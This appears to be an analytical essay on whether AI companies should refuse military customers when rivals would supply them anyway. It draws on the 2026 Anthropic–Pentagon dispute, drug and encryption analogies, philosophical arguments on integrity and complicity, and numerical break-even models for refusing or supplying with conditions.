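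An AI supplier's situation resembles that of a state with little heroin when its model has a capability that no other available model has. Claude Mythos Preview probably had such a capability for some months in 2026. A state's heroin supply could stay low for years, but open-weight models have recently caught up in cybersecurity within about half a year.

### What decided the results

| Restriction | Who supplied the substitute | Who bore the harm | What remained afterward |
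|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drones | Mostly China | People in the countries attacked | Chinese drones and defense ties |
| Strong encryption | The same American companies | Anyone using an affected site | Weak modes on servers |
| Crushable OxyContin | Generic drug makers and illegal dealers | Mostly drug users | A larger illegal market, if Powell and Pacula are right |

A close substitute makes switching more likely but not necessarily more harmful. Generic oxycodone was almost the same drug as OxyContin, so people who switched to it faced similar risks and the redesign did little for them. Heroin was less similar and more dangerous. Restrictions backfire most when the substitute is both easy to get and much more harmful, which is also when the break-even switching rate is lowest. By this reasoning, replacing Claude with ChatGPT is closer to the switch to generic pills, while a unit that turned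 to a small model altered never to refuse would be closer to the switch to heroin.

It also matters who supplies the substitute. Buyers of illegal drugs couldn't tell what was in them, so fentanyl reached people who had never wanted it. Most AI substitutes come from known companies, and outsiders can test them. A copy of a model that a stranger has altered and posted online is riskier, because its user may not know everything the stranger changed.

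When the harm falls on other people, the user has less reason to choose the substitute carefully. A heroin user risks their own life, and a hospital that picks a poor security model may lose its own data. But a targeting model's errors kill people who had no part in choosing it, as with the drones in Yemen. So a supplier that refuses a military customer can't assume that self-interest will keep the customer from using a worse model.

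Judging a restriction early can also be misleading. A study of OxyContin that ended in 2013 would have found a small effect on total deaths, and encryption experts in 2000 could have thought the export rules no longer mattered. AI models go out of date faster than drones or web servers, so a poor substitute may not stay in use for long. But the contracts, software and habits a user builds around it could last much longer, even if the original supplier later drops its restriction.

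## The case for refusing even when others will supply

The replaceability argument for supplying a military customer is that someone else will do it anyway, and do it worse. Parts of the argument have come up in public. After the Hugging Face break-in, David Sacks applied it to security work, seeing no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used part of it as a buyer, telling Anthropic that the Pentagon had plenty of other vendors. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that the company's terms protect against unacceptable use better than those of companies that rely mainly on usage policies. A company that believes this has a reason to take the contract before a less careful rival does. However, OpenAI's stated reasons were that the military needs strong models and that the company wanted to calm the dispute.

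The safety argument against refusing only works if the substitute is worse. If ChatGPT does Maven's work as well as Claude did, refusing might have been pointless, but it did no harm, so even a small benefit would justify it.

### Anthropic's reasons and the Pentagon's reply

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for each of the company's two limits (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved, might one day prove critical to national defense, but that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

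That reason applies to every company's current models, so it does not by itself answer the argument that another company will supply the model if Anthropic refuses. An autonomous weapon running on a less reliable model than Claude would be even more dangerous. Anthropic also has to show that refusing makes such a weapon less likely, or at least delays it.

Amodei argued that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A better model may do more harm in this kind of surveillance. Suppose an agency uses purchased phone records to identify 1,000 people at a protest. A frontier model correctly names 900 of them and wrongly names 20 people who weren't there, while a substitute correctly names 600 and wrongly names 70. Refusing to supply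 the frontier model keeps 300 more protesters anonymous but puts 50 more bystanders under suspicion. Someone who thinks the surveillance itself is wrong could reasonably prefer that the agency use the weaker model.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either use, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Officials objected to a company having any say in the matter. Fox News also quotes Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, as saying operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

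The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supports President Trump's policies, filed a brief for the government in the appeal. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argues that constitutionally accountable officials must make decisions about war, and that a company cannot sell itself as indispensable and then decide when the country may use its technology. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. He objects to a vendor becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

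This is a good argument against letting a supplier interrupt an operation, but it is weaker against limits that both sides agreed to beforehand, as the Pentagon and Anthropic had. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, calls "all lawful use" the unusual term, not the limits. Thayer also accepts that a company may decline the government's business, so he objects to selling with conditions, not to refusing to sell. Military opinion was also divided, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a brief supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

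The scope of "lawful" use is also unclear. Interviewed in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center doubted that the disputed uses were lawful. He said large-scale AI analysis of Americans' data conflicts with the Fourth Amendment, and that autonomous weapons may be unable to tell civilians from military targets, as the law of war requires. He wants Congress to set the rules, which would also satisfy AFPI's demand that accountable officials decide.

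### What refusing can achieve

Refusing can delay a use or make it more expensive. In the Pentagon's case, it did little to delay ordinary work, because staff kept using Claude while engineers installed its replacements. By May 1, the department had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Some of these mainly sell chips or cloud services, but OpenAI, Google and xAI were all competing for the work, so losing one supplier probably didn't raise prices much.

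A refusal could delay fully autonomous weapons for longer. OpenAI also says it will not put its models on edge devices (computers in the field, such as one inside a drone). A weapons developer who wanted a language model on board would have to use an open-weight model or find a more willing supplier, then adapt the model to the weapon.

Refusing can also backfire if the government forces a company to supply, as Hegseth threatened to do. The newsletter Understanding AI warned that a Claude retrained against Anthropic's will might misbehave in unexpected ways, and would probably be months behind the best commercial models because Anthropic would not assign its best researchers to it. The military would then have had a worse model than the one Anthropic could have sold it willingly.

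### Whether rivals kept the limits

A refusal may also push rival suppliers to ask for similar limits. OpenAI has published part of its contract, and journalists have reported some of the terms of Google's.

| | Anthropic, before the break | OpenAI | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | "Should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
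| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control | "Should not" be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, cloud-only access, OpenAI's own filters and security-cleared staff | No right to veto lawful government decisions |

OpenAI's surveillance limit is the best evidence that a refusal can lead to stricter terms. The first version was tied to existing law, which lets the government buy personal data. On March 2, three days after Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI added a ban on tracking Americans with purchased data, the practice Amodei had complained about. It also said the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

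Anthropic's refusal probably helped push OpenAI to improve its deal with the Pentagon. *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here's Why* (Urwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the original deal had been rushed, and that hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a petition asking their companies to follow Anthropic. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI would have faced much less pressure to improve its own.

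The new wording still leaves gaps. It covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, but Toh points out that monitoring foreign targets inevitably collects Americans' messages. Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's forbids mass surveillance of foreigners.

OpenAI's weapons limit is weaker than Anthropic's. Toh says the department has never banned fully autonomous weapons and only requires senior leaders to review them. If those leaders approved a weapon that needed no human control, OpenAI's clause would apparently allow its models to direct it. OpenAI says later changes in law or policy cannot loosen its limits, but only the sentence about testing in the published text refers to a dated version of the rules.

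OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the model. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, wrote that "deployment architecture matters more than contract language", because a model available only through the cloud cannot be built into a weapon. That rules out drones that carry the model on board, but a model in a data center could still choose targets for drones that stay in radio contact, so OpenAI would also need its filters or staff to detect this use.

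Google's reported terms are weaker still. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes a clause stating that the model "is not intended for, and should not be used for" the two purposes without human oversight. On one reading, this would allow mass surveillance if a person supervised it. The Next Web reports that the government can also ask Google to adjust its safety settings. More than 600 employees had urged the company not to sign, according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. A spokesperson replied that offering commercial models on standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. But Google did drop out of a $100 million military drone swarm contest in February after an ethics review.

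OpenAI and Google both have limits in writing, so The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon’s terms* goes too far in concluding that the Pentagon will replace any company that sets limits with one that does not. But outsiders can't tell how effective those limits are. In July, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, complained that the department had released no meaningful information about the safeguards in its contracts.

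The court ruling against Anthropic may also discourage other suppliers from asking for more. According to Bot Mutiny, the dissenting judge warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

### What a supplier loses by leaving

A company that stops supplying a customer loses influence over how the customer uses AI. OpenAI says its security-cleared researchers will help improve the systems it supplies, and that it will join a Pentagon working group on privacy and new AI capabilities. Anthropic had less influence to lose because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's role in the Pentagon's model tests was limited to responding to feedback and requests.

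Anthropic regained some influence within weeks through Mythos, a model that probably had no equal at the time. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together on it, and the company stayed in frequent contact with several agencies about the model's use. A supplier that refuses is most likely to keep its influence when the government has no good substitute for its model, and the replaceability argument hardly applies then.

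### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is an unemployed chemist with small children and poor health. An older colleague offers to get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to a rival who will pursue the research more zealously.

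Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on everyone's well-being, seems to imply that George should accept the job, because his family would have an income and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's deepest commitments as just one more item to weigh against what his rival would do. He argued that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, and that ignoring this is an attack on their integrity.

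The colleague wants George to take the job because George would do it less effectively than his rival. The replaceability argument for military AI is instead a case for choosing the supplier who would do the work most effectively. That makes sense if the aim is to avoid bombing trucks by mistake, but for mass surveillance, the colleague's reasoning would favor leaving the job to whoever has the worst model.

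Although a company has no conscience, the people who run it and work there do. Anthropic told the district court that dropping its limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The usual objection to arguments from integrity is that they let people avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer the consequences. Much of the harm from George's refusal falls on his family. If a worse model replaces Claude in Maven, the harm falls on strangers in a war zone. Integrity is therefore a better reason for refusing uses that the supplier thinks are wrong in themselves than for refusing work it considers legitimate, which is how Anthropic saw most of the Pentagon's work.

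A separate concern is complicity, which means sharing responsibility for a wrong by knowingly helping with it. A getaway driver is complicit in a robbery even if another driver was ready to take the job, so being replaceable is no excuse. But someone can be complicit and still have acted for the best, for instance by staying in a bad organization to prevent something worse. A supplier is complicit only if the customer does something wrong, so helping an analyst summarize intelligence in a lawful war may not count as complicity.

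### When every supplier has the same excuse

Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). In his best-known example, 100 bandits raid a village of 100 people, and each steals one villager's bowl of 100 beans. On the next raid, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice what any one bandit took, yet they all go hungry. Glover argues that each bandit is still responsible for a share of the total harm equal to 100 beans.

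By the same reasoning, ten companies that each supply a tenth of a surveillance system cannot all say that their part is too small to matter. But this doesn't answer a company that says someone else would take its place. If a reserve bandit steps in whenever one stays home, staying home saves no beans. Someone who judges only by consequences then needs some other effect to justify refusing, such as the influence of the refusal on what others do.

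The harm in each case determines how likely other developers must be to follow before it makes sense for one to refuse. In the earlier example, an intelligence staff makes 14 errors a month with model A, 20 with model B and 10 unaided. If A's maker refuses alone and all the work moves to B, errors rise to 20. If B's maker then refuses too, errors fall to 10. A's maker should refuse if it thinks the chance of B's maker following is above 60 percent. If the chance is lower, A's maker could promise to refuse if B's maker does the same, which avoids the harm of refusing alone.

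### Harm reduction

In public health, harm reduction means accepting that a risky activity will go on and trying to make it less dangerous. For example, a clinic may give clean needles to people who inject drugs so that they don't catch HIV from shared ones. The clinic doesn't have to approve of drug use, but its policy makes sense only if people would inject anyway and supplying needles doesn't lead many more people to start.

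The first condition holds for most of the Pentagon's AI work, since other models seem to have taken over nearly all of what Claude did. No one has shown that it holds for the two uses Anthropic refused, which the department denies wanting. If surveillance would not happen without the model, supplying it would create a new harm rather than make an existing practice safer.

The second condition limits how much supplying A can increase use. B leads to 20 errors for every 14 from A over the same number of decisions, so supplying A reduces errors only if staff make fewer than about 1,430 decisions with A for every 1,000 they would have made with B. Hegseth said in January that he wanted an "AI first warfighting force across all domains", so use will probably grow whichever company supplies the models, and only the extra growth caused by a better model counts toward the limit.

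The first supplier has a weaker claim to be reducing harm than later ones do. Amodei says Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks. OpenAI says it initially stayed off them because its safeguards weren't ready. If Anthropic had waited too, staff on those networks might have had no frontier model for some time, so Anthropic could not argue in 2024 that they would otherwise be using a worse one. By February 2026, it could make that argument, because staff had come to rely on Claude and rivals were preparing to replace it.

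### Supplying with conditions

A company can offer its model with limits it can enforce, as a middle option between full supply and full refusal. In the earlier example, unrestricted use of either model does extra harm equal to 3 errors a month. Suppose enforceable limits would prevent two-thirds of that harm, and that a customer who doesn't get A moves all its work to B.

| Outcome | Harm per month, in errors |
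|---|---|
| A without limits | 14 + 3 = 17 |
| A with limits, if the customer accepts them | 14 + 1 = 15 |
| B without limits, if the customer rejects them or A's maker refuses outright | 20 + 3 = 23 |

Insisting on limits then does less harm on average than full supply if the customer is more than 75 percent likely to accept. At 50 percent, insisting does an average of 19 errors' worth of harm, 2 more than full supply. It could still be worthwhile if it set a precedent, because each additional customer of the same size that accepted such limits would reduce the harm by 2. If B were as accurate as A, B without limits would also do 17 errors' worth of harm, so insisting could not do more harm than full supply. A company could also ask for limits and back down if the customer objects, but a customer who expects that will always object.

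None of this works unless the limits can be enforced. In cybersecurity, suppliers can verify defenders in advance and close the accounts of those who break the rules. OpenAI's Pentagon deal comes closest to this in military work, since the company says it can run and update its own filters and end the contract if the department breaks the terms. Units without a connection to the cloud would still need another model. Indirect use is also hard to detect. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations told Hendrix that a model might end up running license plate readers or being used by data brokers, and she did not see how Anthropic could monitor that.

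Enforceable limits also carry a legal risk. To justify excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". OpenAI says it keeps full control over its safeguards on the Pentagon's systems, which seems to give it more power over a working model than Anthropic had. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court held that the supply chain risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why". By that reasoning, the Pentagon could one day treat OpenAI's filters as such a risk too.

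Joint testing could settle part of the disagreement about weapons. The supplier and the military could agree on how reliable a model must be for a particular use, test it in realistic conditions and lift the limit once it passes. To be 95 percent confident that a weapon attacks the wrong object less than once in 1,000 engagements, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. Testing could not settle the dispute over surveillance, because Anthropic would still object even if the model never made a mistake.
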